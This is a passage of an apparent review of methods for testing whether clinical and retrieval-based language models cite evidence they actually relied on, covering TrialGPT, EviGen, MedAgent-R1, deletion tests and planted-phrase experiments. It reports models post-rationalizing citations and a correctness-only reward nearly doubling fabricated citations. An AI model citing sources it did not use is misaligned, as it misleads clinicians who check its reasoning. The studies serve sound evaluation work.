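Knowing how much of the note a model cites would also help. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) reports this figure alongside precision and recall. Andrew asked Mistral Small, a language model, whether the diagnosis in a synthetic note came before, after or at the same time as the start of treatment. The model had to copy out the passage that showed this. Andrew scored the quotations by character because they can begin and end anywhere.

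On the 379 scorable notes for which the model gave an answer, it quoted 85.0% of the reference passage on average. Of the text it quoted, 86.4% was in the reference passage, and its quotations covered 33.9% of the note. These figures imply that the reference passages also took up about a third of the note. Quoting the whole note would therefore have given perfect recall but a precision of only about 35%, so the model was selecting text. But the median note had 33 words, and picking out a third of it is, as Andrew acknowledges, a modest achievement. It is little evidence of whether the model could find one line in a hospital record that covers ten years.

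The same Mistral model located and checked the reference passages in Andrew's answer key, so its score partly reflects agreement with itself. TrialGPT's evaluation has a milder version of this problem, because the physicians read its explanations before marking sentences. Andrew's first answer key was worse, because its passages dated from before a rewrite of the notes and no longer matched the text exactly. As a result, every system scored 0% on recall, however well it quoted.

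### The claim that TrialGPT "can faithfully locate relevant sentences"

Jin and colleagues conclude from the sentence scores that TrialGPT "can faithfully locate relevant sentences in patient notes", and they also describe its explanations as faithful in the abstract. Both claims rest on physicians' judgments, which are evidence of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. A clinician who follows one of TrialGPT's citations in a similar note will usually find text that a physician considers relevant, which makes the label quicker to check. The scores don't show whether GPT-4's choice of label depended on that text.

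A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it. TrialGPT writes the explanation and sentence numbers before the label, so they can influence the label. Jin and colleagues chose this order to ground the sentence numbers and the label in the explanation.

However, the whole note is still in the model's input when it writes the label, so it can use a sentence it never cited, as it apparently did with the boy's age and sex, or ignore one it did cite. The explanation also often reveals the decision before the model lists any sentences. In the pregnancy example, the explanation ends by stating that pregnancy is "not applicable". The model had already committed to an answer when it chose what to cite, so the sentence numbers may be a post-rationalization even though they come before the label.

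To help settle whether the cited sentences drive the decision, someone could delete sentences 0 and 2 from the boy's note and see whether "included" changes to "not enough information". The paper's main text reports no such test. Andrew did remove evidence from notes, and the Mistral model that had quoted so accurately still answered 66 of 238 after an edit meant to delete everything it needed, although some clues may have survived.

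Jin and colleagues also say that the sentence locations help experts oversee the system. In their pilot study, two doctors, both co-authors, screened six invented patients, based on real cases, for six cancer trials. For each patient-trial pair, one doctor used TrialGPT's output and the other did not. TrialGPT reduced screening time by 42.6%. Accuracy was 97.2% with it and 91.7% without it, a difference of two decisions out of 36 that was not statistically significant. The doctors saw the labels and explanations as well as the citations, so the study can't show whether they saved time by finding the evidence faster or by trusting the label.

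### Stated reasons in later trial matchers

*A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) covers 31 articles, only four of which deal solely with single criteria, the level at which TrialGPT cites evidence. The reviewers point out that requiring a perfect match on every criterion often excludes patients who could take part in practice, and that one team got better results by giving more weight to important criteria. An average sentence score gives important criteria no extra weight, so a system could score well by citing well on minor criteria, even if it cites badly on the one that decides the case.

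Some later systems don't cite the patient's record. JEV, one of the two models that He and colleagues tested, returns a label and a probability for each possible label, with no explanation. The researchers recommend that clinicians verify its labels against the record, which means finding the evidence themselves. This is less convenient than having TrialGPT's sentence numbers, but JEV's output doesn't imply that the model used particular sentences.

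The researchers behind *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* tested whether the reasons a system gives for rejecting a patient are the ones that matter to its decision. They applied the test to TrialGPT and to several other systems:

1. When a system rejects a patient, a language model extracts the stated reasons from its output.
2. The model edits the patient's note as little as possible so that those reasons no longer hold.
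3. A separate check by a language model discards edits that miss a reason, create a new one or make no clinical sense.
4. The original system judges the edited note.

If the stated reasons were the real and complete ones, the decision should change to eligible. It did in 61.1% of cases for TrialGPT running on GPT-4.1, and in 26.6% to 65.0% for the other systems. One of these, a simple prompt that asked for a decision and a short justification, reached 48.9%. A version that explicitly asked what would have to change for the patient to qualify reached 57.7%, so asking for decisive reasons helped only a little.

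The remaining 38.9% of TrialGPT's cases don't all show that its reasons were unfaithful. TrialGPT gives no overall decision, so the researchers added a rule that rejects a patient if GPT-4.1 labels any inclusion criterion "not included" or any exclusion criterion "excluded". A patient who is still ineligible after the edit must have at least one such label. GPT-4.1 may have kept a label after the edit removed the stated reason for it, which would count against the explanation. But the extraction step may have missed a reason TrialGPT gave, or the edit may have been faulty. A clinician who audited a sample of edits from all the systems judged about 80% of them valid. If a fifth of the edits to TrialGPT's notes were invalid, its rate on the valid ones could be anywhere from about 51% to 76%.

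The result may not apply to the original TrialGPT either. In this study, TrialGPT with GPT-4.1 was 59.2% accurate on whole trials, on a set where about half the pairs were eligible, compared with 77.4% with the older GPT-4o. The test also examined the written reasons and ignored the cited sentence numbers, so whether TrialGPT's decisions depend on the sentences it cites remains untested.

Another system, ZSPM, shows how agreement and reliance can diverge. A clinician gave 16 of its explanations an average of 4.25 out of 5 for how well their claims could be traced to the patient's chart. Yet when the researchers removed ZSPM's stated reasons for rejecting a patient, it stopped rejecting the patient in only 26.6% of cases, the lowest rate in the editing test. The explanations would have given a reader little warning of this, though the two results come from different prompts and one clinician's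 ratings of 16 cases are a small sample.

In the researchers' own system, VERDICT, a solver makes the decision instead of the language model. The model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's note into logical statements, and the solver, a program that checks whether such statements can all be true together, works out whether the patient qualifies. The solver can also find the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. Those facts determine the decision by construction, but only if the model has translated the note correctly. If the model misreads an INR of 1.8 as 4.8, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong value and reach the wrong decision.

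## Quotation checks: whether the cited text exists and supports the claim

Some systems attach a verbatim quotation to each claim, with a pointer to the note it came from, so that a clinician can catch a misread value more easily. Without needing an answer key, a program can search the note for the quoted words, and a clinician or a model judge (a second language model) can decide whether those words support the claim.

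### How EviGen selects and quotes evidence

*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts a patient's risk and quotes the patient's notes to explain the prediction. In one test, the system used MIMIC-IV discharge notes to predict whether a patient would die within a year of leaving hospital. In two others, it used early childhood records to predict whether a child would later be diagnosed with autism or ADHD. The childhood records average more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so few clinicians could read one in full to check a prediction.

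EviGen works in five steps:

1. Software splits the notes into passages of 200 tokens and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the patient's diagnosis codes.
2. A set of search queries picks out passages and codes. Nobody writes these queries. They are also lists of numbers, and training adjusts them until the text they find helps to predict the outcome.
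3. A small predictor calculates the risk from what the queries found.
4. A method called integrated gradients divides the prediction among the passages. Each one gets a score, which is positive if the passage raised the risk and negative if it lowered it.
5. A language model receives the risk, the highest-scoring passages and their scores. For each passage it writes a summary, a verbatim quotation with the note's ID, and a sentence or two of reasoning. It ends with a paragraph that draws the factors together.

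EviGen's queries look for text that predicts an outcome, rather than text that resembles a question as ordinary search does. In one example, the system picked out a line recording a child's birth at 32 weeks as evidence of ADHD risk. Very preterm birth is a known risk factor, but the line doesn't mention attention or hyperactivity, so a search for those words could easily miss it.

### One quotation through both checks

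Li and colleagues print a full explanation for a patient with a predicted 88% risk of dying within a year. The first factor is chronic heart failure, "with recent weight fluctuations and declining exercise tolerance". The quotation beneath it, from a discharge summary, mentions that a cardiologist is following the patient's heart failure and that his weight has varied between 153 and 162 pounds over the past six months.

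The first check is a string match. Software converts the quotation and the note to lower case and evens out the spacing. It then slides the quotation along the note, counts how many characters match in order at each position, and keeps the best result as a percentage. EviGen flags quotations that score below 90%, and it did not flag this one.

The second check is whether the quotation justifies the claim. The quotation supports the part about weight but contains nothing about exercise. EviGen's verifier, a small language model that checks each step of the explanation for errors, marked this factor as a possible hallucination. The claim could still be true, since another part of the record may describe the patient's exercise tolerance, but a clinician who reads only the quotation can't tell.

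The verifier passed the other four factors, although at least two have the same problem. One factor is stage IV kidney disease, but its quotation contains only two creatinine results, which measure kidney function. Another is atrial fibrillation, but its quotation mentions only a pacemaker and Coumadin, a brand of warfarin. The verifier also reads the selected passages, so it may have found the missing details near the quoted words.

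The string match has weaknesses of its own. Li and colleagues chose a fuzzy match so that stray punctuation would not cause a failure, but it also lets through a wrong digit. Here are four possible quotations from the six-sentence warfarin note:

| Quotation | Exact match | Fuzzy match |
|---|---|---|
| "INR 4.8 on admission" | Pass | Pass (100) |
| "INR 1.8 on admission" | Fail | Pass (95) |
| "active bleeding" | Pass | Pass (100) |
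| "the INR was 4.8 when he arrived" | Fail | Fail |

The second quotation is false, but 19 of its 20 characters match the note. The third copies "active bleeding" exactly from "No active bleeding", which reverses the meaning. The fourth is accurate but reworded, and it is the only one that fails both versions of the check. A judge who sees the quotation without the note would miss the errors in the second and third, because each would seem to support its false claim.

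### EviGen's results

To score the explanations, Li and colleagues had each system give exactly five factors. The first stage, a string match, checks that every quotation cites a real note and appears in it. In the second stage, GPT-4o checks the explanation without seeing the patient's record. It assesses whether the reasoning for each factor follows from the quotation and adds no new facts, and whether the closing paragraph follows from the five factors. An explanation passes only if it passes all 22 checks.

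The researchers compared EviGen with two other ways of supplying evidence to the same language models. One gave the model the whole record, and the other gave it passages that resembled a list of known risk factors. These are the shares of explanations that passed every check on the mortality task, in percent:

| Language model | Whole record | Similar passages | EviGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 | 13.7 | 58.8 |
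| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.0 | 53.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.8 | 43.2 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1 | 32.0 | 64.6 |

EviGen had the highest pass rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The exception was GPT-4o mini on ADHD, which passed 68.7% of the time with similar passages and 60.8% with EviGen. Across the three tasks, EviGen's pass rates ranged from 26.7% to 68.3%, so even in its best combination, about a third of explanations had at least one failure.

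Most of the improvement came from quotations matching the notes more often. On the mortality task, all five of GPT-4o mini's quotations matched the notes in 24.9% of explanations when it had the whole record, and in 72.9% with EviGen. Because one mismatch fails the whole explanation, both figures understate the accuracy of individual quotations. If each quotation had the same independent chance of matching, those rates would correspond to about 76% and 94% of quotations. A model given a few short passages has less text to misquote, and a further experiment suggests that the layout matters too. Pairing each step of the explanation with one passage raised the overall pass rate by 10 to 21 points, and choosing passages by their contribution to the prediction added another 3 to 12.

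The two stages measure whether a quotation exists and whether it supports the claim, though Li and colleagues call the combined result "faithfulness". Neither stage tests whether the rest of the record agrees with the quotation. If the warfarin note had a later line recording that the INR had fallen to 2.5, the quotation "INR 4.8 on admission" would still pass both stages as support for withholding the dose. The stages also don't test whether the prediction is correct, and predictions were much less reliable for ADHD than for mortality. Six of seven medical students preferred EviGen's explanations to two alternatives, but the students had no access to the records and had to assume that the quotations were genuine.

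The verifier is also less reliable than one would expect from its headline results. It learned from explanations that GPT-4o mini had deliberately corrupted, and it caught errors of that kind very well. But when the researchers had it rank ten naturally written explanations for each of 300 patients, 42% of the lowest-ranked ones passed GPT-4o's check, compared with 54% of the rest. The researchers describe the verifier as a preliminary screening tool.

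### Quotations that support only part of a claim

*Verifiable by Construction* found the reverse, that models copied accurately but quoted too little. Its fourteen models quoted from four American clinical guidelines, on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and heart disease prevention, rather than from patient records. Patient notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, unlike the edited prose of guidelines, so the same models may copy them less accurately.

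The researchers had GPT-4o mini write 222 questions from the guidelines, and gave every model the same relevant sections with each question. The models had to follow each claim with a short verbatim quotation. The claims then went through a series of filters:

1. A language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. A program checks that the claim has a citation.
3. A program checks that a quotation attached to the claim appears in the cited section. It ignores differences in case and formatting and allows an ellipsis, but a wrong digit fails.
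4. A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, decides whether the quotations support all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it.

This table shows the percentage of each model's claims left after each filter:

| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
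| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

Many of the small models' claims failed the early filters because the models left out citations or altered the quoted wording. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, the share that the quotation fully supported (the researchers' "strict support") ranged from 33.8% for Kimi K3 to 79.0% for GPT-5 mini.

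Most of the shortfall came from details that the quotations didn't support. Claude Opus 5, for instance, wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not when to start. Opus 5 also wrote long sentences, which have more details to support. Its strict rate was 59.3% for claims under 25 words and 28.1% for those of 35 words or more. GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 5 at every length, so length doesn't explain everything.

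The missing evidence was usually in the guideline sections that the model had received. Searching those sections for text to support the extra details raised the share of Opus 5's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. The gap was partly due to the instructions, which asked for a short quotation. Asking instead for a quotation that supports every point of the claim raised strict support by 11.3 points on average. A low strict rate therefore means that a clinician can't verify the whole claim from the quotation alone, not that the model invented the rest.

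This helps explain why copying was the harder check for EviGen but support was the harder one here. EviGen's language models were mostly older, they had to quote messy notes, and an explanation failed if even one of its five quotations was bad. EviGen also checked support only for explanations in which every quotation matched.

### Rewarding a model for supported claims

Training can also improve citations, although the wrong reward makes them worse. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trains a model to answer medical exam questions using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model searches clinical guidelines, drug information and PubMed abstracts, lists claims with numbered citations to the passages it found, and then answers. It uses no patient data and does not have to quote the passages it cites.

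Chen and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples, then continued in two different ways. One version earned a reward only for correct answers. The other, MedAgent-R1, also had to support its claims. The researchers measured fabrication on a stratified sample of 800 questions, with 200 from each of four exam collections and a balance of difficulty:

| Training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims |
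|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then reward for correct answers and support | 75.1% | 4.7% |

The fall from 31.8% to 4.7% is thus a difference between two versions of the model, both of which started at 16.5%. "Fabricated" is also a strong word, because the study applies it to any claim that has no citation or is not supported by any passage it cites, even if the claim is true.

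Rewarding the model only for correct answers nearly doubled its fabrication rate. Chen and colleagues' explanation, which amounts to post-rationalization, is that a correct answer from memory earned full marks whatever citations the model added afterwards.

MedAgent-R1's reward removes that advantage. During training, a separate program estimates the probability that each claim follows from the passages it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support score is the average. If any claim falls short, the support score is −0.5 and the model also loses its point for a correct answer. The total is:

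reward = 1 for a correct answer (only if every claim passes) + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × relevance of searches − 0.1 × share of the search budget used

Suppose the model answers correctly after two relevant searches out of a permitted eight, and its claims have an average support score of 0.9. It earns 1 + 0.45 + 0.2 − 0.025 = 1.625. If one claim scores only 0.6, the model loses the point for a correct answer, and the total falls to 0 − 0.25 + 0.2 − 0.025 = −0.075. Making that point depend on support matters a great deal. When the researchers kept the support score but gave the point for every correct answer, fabrication was 12.8%.

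A model trained against one scorer may learn to exploit its quirks. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using a different judge, GPT-5.5, to measure fabrication. They measured what they call "citation faithfulness", which means that a claim cites at least one passage that supports it. In their limitations, they distinguish this from causal faithfulness, which is whether the evidence influenced the decision, and state that their method can enforce only that the cited evidence supports the claim.

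### How closely model judges agree with people

These results depend on model judges. People can also disagree about whether a quotation supports a claim, so it is fair to compare a judge's agreement with people to how often people agree with each other.

For *Verifiable by Construction*, two annotators labeled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa was 0.858 and 0.810 between the judge and each annotator, and 0.853 between the two annotators, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But 70 pairs is a small sample, and both annotators were among the paper's authors.

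Whenever the annotators and the judge disagreed, the judge's rating was stricter. Both annotators accepted all 30 pairs that the judge had rated fully supported. Of the 30 it had rated partly supported, one annotator considered four to be fully supported and the other considered five. If the same proportions applied to Claude Opus 5, its strict support rate among claims with a verbatim quotation would rise from 37.8% to about 46–48%, still far below GPT-5 mini's.

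Other model judges were stricter still. Grok 4.3 put strict support between 24.0% and 65.9%, and its kappa with DeepSeek V4 Flash was 0.647. GPT-5 mini remained first and Kimi K3 last under all three judges, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Chen and colleagues had two physicians check 300 cited claims. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 between the physicians and GPT-5.5, and 0.87 between the two physicians. GPT-5.5 was again stricter, mainly where a claim needed one step of medical inference. For example, a source advises against a drug when a measure of kidney function is below 30, and the claim is that a patient at 72 needs no dose change. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences, and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. A strict judge may therefore reject citations that a doctor would find adequate.

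The physicians put fabrication at 29.9% for the version rewarded only for correct answers and 5.2% for MedAgent-R1, close to the automated figures. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had called fabricated, so the physicians' figures should differ from the automated ones more than they do. The physicians' review therefore confirms a large gap between the two versions, but not the exact rates.

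For EviGen, Li and colleagues report no comparison of the GPT-4o judge with clinicians, so it is unclear whether the judge was too strict or too lenient.

### Claims that need more than one quotation

Some conclusions depend on a whole stretch of the record, including what is missing from it. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on 750 such cases, built from MIMIC-IV records. A system searches a patient's notes, test results and medications, consults clinical guidelines, and answers a question with yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It must cite the evidence for its answer.

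One question is whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The criterion is a creatinine level at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline, or at least 1.5 times the baseline. The baseline and one high result can support a "yes". A "no" requires at least two results from those 48 hours, and no result in that period can meet the criterion. A quotation of one normal result would pass a string match and agree with a "no", but the record might contain a high result from a few hours later.

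Chatrath and colleagues therefore score coverage as well as the support for individual claims. For each type of question, they list four to eleven findings that the evidence should include and the parts of the record where these belong. They also log every search, so they can catch a system that cites a record it never opened, but not one that opens a record and then ignores it.

The sixteen systems tested gave the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Discounting correct verdicts that involved a prohibited shortcut lowered the scores by 4.8 to 14.8 points and changed the ranking. The reference verdicts came mostly from three AI systems, so "right" usually means agreement with other models. The three systems all agreed on 556 cases. Clinicians reviewed a sample and decided the 11 cases on which all three differed.

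Checking text against the wider record also differs from checking the quotation attached to it. Chatrath and colleagues cite VeriFact-BHC, a dataset for testing whether clinical text is consistent with a patient's notes, as an example of work on checking against the record. Such a check could confirm the "declining exercise tolerance" in EviGen's explanation if another note described it. The quotation would still be inadequate, because the clinician would have to find that note.

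### Supported quotations that played no part in the decision

Both checks compare text with text, so they can't detect that Model B copied the pharmacist's advice in the warfarin note. Model B could still pass both by quoting "INR 4.8 on admission" word for word.

EviGen's predictor calculates the risk before the language model writes its reasoning, so the reasoning cannot have affected the prediction. The instructions also require the reasoning for each factor to match the direction of its score, so if a passage raised the predicted risk, the language model has to write an explanation of why it would, whether or not that explanation has anything to do with the predictor's calculation.

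The scores connect the evidence to the prediction, which most citations don't do. But each score applies to a whole passage, and the language model selects which words to quote from it. If a passage mentions both a raised creatinine and a conversation about hospice care, the hospice conversation might account for most of the score while the explanation quotes the creatinine.

Li and colleagues also ran the predictor on only the five highest-scoring passages. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, was 0.868, compared with 0.871 normally and 0.661 with five passages chosen by similarity. The high-scoring passages therefore contain nearly everything the predictor needs to rank patients well. The experiment did not test the quoted sentences separately, and individual patients' predictions may have changed even though the AUC barely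 did.

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether their models relied on retrieved passages, by replacing them with passages retrieved for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points for MedAgent-R1 and by 5.2 points for the version rewarded for correct answers alone. Rewarding support as well as correctness seems to have made the model depend more on what it retrieved. The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper describes a test on the 800-question sample but reports starting accuracies identical to those for the full exam collections.

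MedAgent-R1 still answered 58.5% of the questions correctly when given irrelevant passages, compared with 75.1% normally. It could therefore answer many questions correctly without the evidence it would have cited, though a judge would probably have found most of those citations well supported. Because the test replaced all the passages at once, it also doesn't show which individual citations mattered.

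## Deletion tests: whether the model relied on what it cited

Models A and B both cite sentences 1, 2 and 3 of the warfarin note, but Model B copied its advice from the pharmacist in sentence 5. A deletion test can tell them apart, because removing the cited sentences should change Model A's advice but not Model B's.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets that include film reviews, claims for fact-checking and reports of clinical trials. In each dataset, people marked the snippets of text that justify the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues score the snippets a model picks for agreement with these markings, and separately for their effect on the model's output. The scores for effect use the probability that the model gives to its own answer:

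comprehensiveness = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | input without the cited text)

sufficiency = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | cited text only)

The "answer" is whatever the model chose when it had the full input, right or wrong, so both formulas can be computed without an answer key. High comprehensiveness means the model's confidence in that answer fell when the cited text was removed. A negative value means its confidence rose, which would be odd if the text were the reason for the answer.

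Sufficiency is easy to misread because a lower value is better. A value near zero means the cited text alone preserves the answer. Some later papers reverse the subtraction to make higher values better, so readers need to check which version each paper uses before comparing figures across papers.

DeYoung and colleagues found that the word rankings closest to people's judgments can be worse than others at identifying the words a model relied on. They compared three ways of ranking the words in a text by importance: attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the model's internal summary of the text; gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word; and LIME, which alters the input repeatedly and fits a simple model to the results. Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, but on all seven, deleting the words it ranked highest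 had less effect than deleting those chosen by gradients or LIME.

The clinical trial reports are an extreme case. Doctors supplied some of the markings, and attention scored 0.506 for agreement with them, compared with 0.014 for a random ranking. But its comprehensiveness score was −0.002, no better than random. The model was poor at this task, so it may have made little use of any evidence. All the models in these experiments were small classifiers, much simpler than current language models.

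### The measures on the warfarin note

Suppose the two models give these probabilities, all invented, to the advice to withhold the dose:

| Sentences the model sees | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All except 1, 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Only 1, 2 and 3 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| All except 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| All except 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| All except 5 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

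Model A's citations score well on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 (higher is better) and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 (lower is better). Model B's citations score badly on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.55.

A model can also score well by citing too much. If Model A added sentence 6, about the walking stick, its comprehensiveness would probably stay at 0.65. If it cited the whole note, its sufficiency would be a perfect zero, and a smaller set of citations would be unlikely to have much higher comprehensiveness. It is therefore fair to compare scores only between citations of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues addressed this by deleting fixed shares of the text, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and averaging the results.

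### What can go wrong with a deletion

Deleting only sentence 2 lowers Model A's probability from 0.95 to 0.94. The admission INR of 4.8 in that sentence did affect the model's advice, but sentence 3 records another high reading, and either one is enough to keep the probability high. Deleting both lowers it to 0.35. Deleting one sentence at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither reading mattered. This is a serious problem for deletion tests on hospital records, which repeat the same facts in many places.

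A capable model can also have a fallback. Suppose Model B copies the pharmacist's entry when there is one and otherwise works from the INR values. Deleting sentence 5 might then leave its probability at 0.90, and deleting sentences 1, 2 and 3 instead would leave it at 0.93. Only deleting all four would change the advice. Given only sentences 1, 2 and 3, this version of Model B would also reach about 0.90, for a sufficiency of 0.05, almost as good as Model A's. Sufficiency measures what a model can do with the cited evidence, which may differ from what it did with the whole note.

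Deletion can also produce a note that no clinician would write. Without sentence 2, the note has a "repeat INR" but no earlier one. A note with only sentence 2 doesn't mention that the patient takes warfarin. The model may then lose confidence because the text is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Changing the INR values to 2.4 and 2.5 would leave a more normal note, although the pharmacist's advice would then look out of place. Wallat and colleagues propose this kind of test. If the relevant information in a cited document is changed, a model that relied on it should change its statement or get the statement from somewhere else.

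A deletion test needs a control in which the researcher removes a similar amount of uncited text. On ERASER's fact-checking dataset, deleting the words that attention ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.037 on average, but deleting random words lowered it by 0.034. Without this control, a researcher might have mistaken the 0.037 drop for evidence that the model relied on the highest-ranked words.

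*ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example with whole documents. A model received ten documents and was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents in the answer key. The researchers then removed the documents one at a time. Removing one of the two cited documents had only a weak effect, while removing each of seven of the eight uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. This is a single case, and the citations can change without the answer changing. But when removing almost any document changes something, a change after removing a cited one is weak evidence that the model relied on it.

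Deleting uncited text can also show where an answer came from. In the warfarin example, removing sentence 5 takes Model B from 0.95 to 0.40.

Chance can also change the advice, because language models usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones. If a model recommends withholding the dose 95% of the time, two runs on the same note will give different advice about 9.5% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting Model B's drop from 0.95 to 0.93 would require roughly 2,200 runs of each version of the note, while Model A's drop to 0.30 would be obvious after a handful. Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the model's probabilities directly, if they have access to them, or by setting the model to choose the most likely word every time.

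### Moving a citation by planting a phrase

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by adding text instead of deleting it. They reasoned that if irrelevant text appears in the model's sources and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. Their model was Command R+, which the company Cohere built specifically to answer from retrieved documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. The experiment had four steps:

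1. Command R+ answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a short phrase that has a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and paste it at the end of a different passage.
3. Command R+ answers the question again with the doctored passage among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether the phrase is in the new answer and whether the model now cites the doctored passage for it.

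A pasted phrase of two or three words gives no information about the question. The researchers therefore took a citation to the doctored passage as a sign that the model had searched for matching words after settling on its answer. The result depended heavily on which passage received the phrase:

| Passage that received the phrase | Questions | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 12% |
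| Judged relevant by the model, but uncited | 702 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 55% |

The paper claims that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and the claim also appears in the abstract of the published version, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. The 57% is the rate at which Command R+ cited one kind of doctored passage. The experiment did not measure what share of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalized. The original phrase reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the percentages seem to leave out the rest, since the 12% is 116 out of 936 cases. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one phrase, so it may have added the doctored passage while keeping the original citation.

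The experiment used Natural Questions rather than clinical questions. A model may well have memorized the facts these questions ask for in training, which makes post-rationalization easy. A model can't have memorized a new patient's INR, but it can still base its advice on one line of the record and cite another, as Model B does.

### A repetition with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller, open-weight model. They allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a model that cited the doctored passage had to drop the original. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the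 same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

When the researchers planted four words in a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited, the citation moved in these shares of cases:

| Dataset | Source of passages | Citation moved |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% |
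| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% |

These rates are far below 57%, but the two studies measured different things. They used different models, and Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence and counted every case, not just those in which the phrase reappeared. The variation between datasets is also a reason not to treat any one rate as a fixed property of a model.

Khan and Bhuyan's main addition was a control that measured how often the model cited the same passage without the planted words. For passages it had not cited before, the rate was zero, because removing the words restores the original input and the model was set to answer identically each time. When a passage had already been cited for another sentence, the model cited it somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them. Without the control, the first figure would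 have looked like widespread post-rationalization. For these passages, planting increased the rate only when the researchers counted citations for the specific sentence they had copied from, and the increase was 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% has no such control, so it may include citations that the model would have made anyway.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one moved them more often on RAGTruth, at 5.9%. The comparison could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it may have missed small improvements. Chen and colleagues saw fabrication nearly double when they rewarded a medical model only for correct answers. Such rewards had a smaller effect in Khan and Bhuyan's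 test, but they didn't fix the citations.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more innocent explanation for some of these results, which is that the doctored passage does contain the added words. If someone added "INR 4.8" to the sentence about the walking stick, a model that cited that sentence for the INR would be pointing to text that contains the value. The experiments are good evidence that citations follow matching words. But it is an inference that the model had already settled on its answer without using the passage, and Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often that inference was justified. Both studies also used models that date from 2024 or were trained from a 2024 model, and current models may behave differently.

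### Citing and answering inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the process that produces a citation inside Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. They ran it twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The researchers then copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other, and measured whether it became more or less likely to add a citation after its answer.

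Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the document mentioned the name in the question ("Uganda"). The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there. When the researchers strengthened the components relevant to citation by 20%, they restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct.

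This suggests that the model cites and answers through at least partly separate processes. If so, matching names would often produce a plausible citation in a hospital note, because sentences that mention warfarin or the INR tend to be relevant. But the researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one model, mainly on questions with a single short document.

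### ContextCite: citations from random deletions

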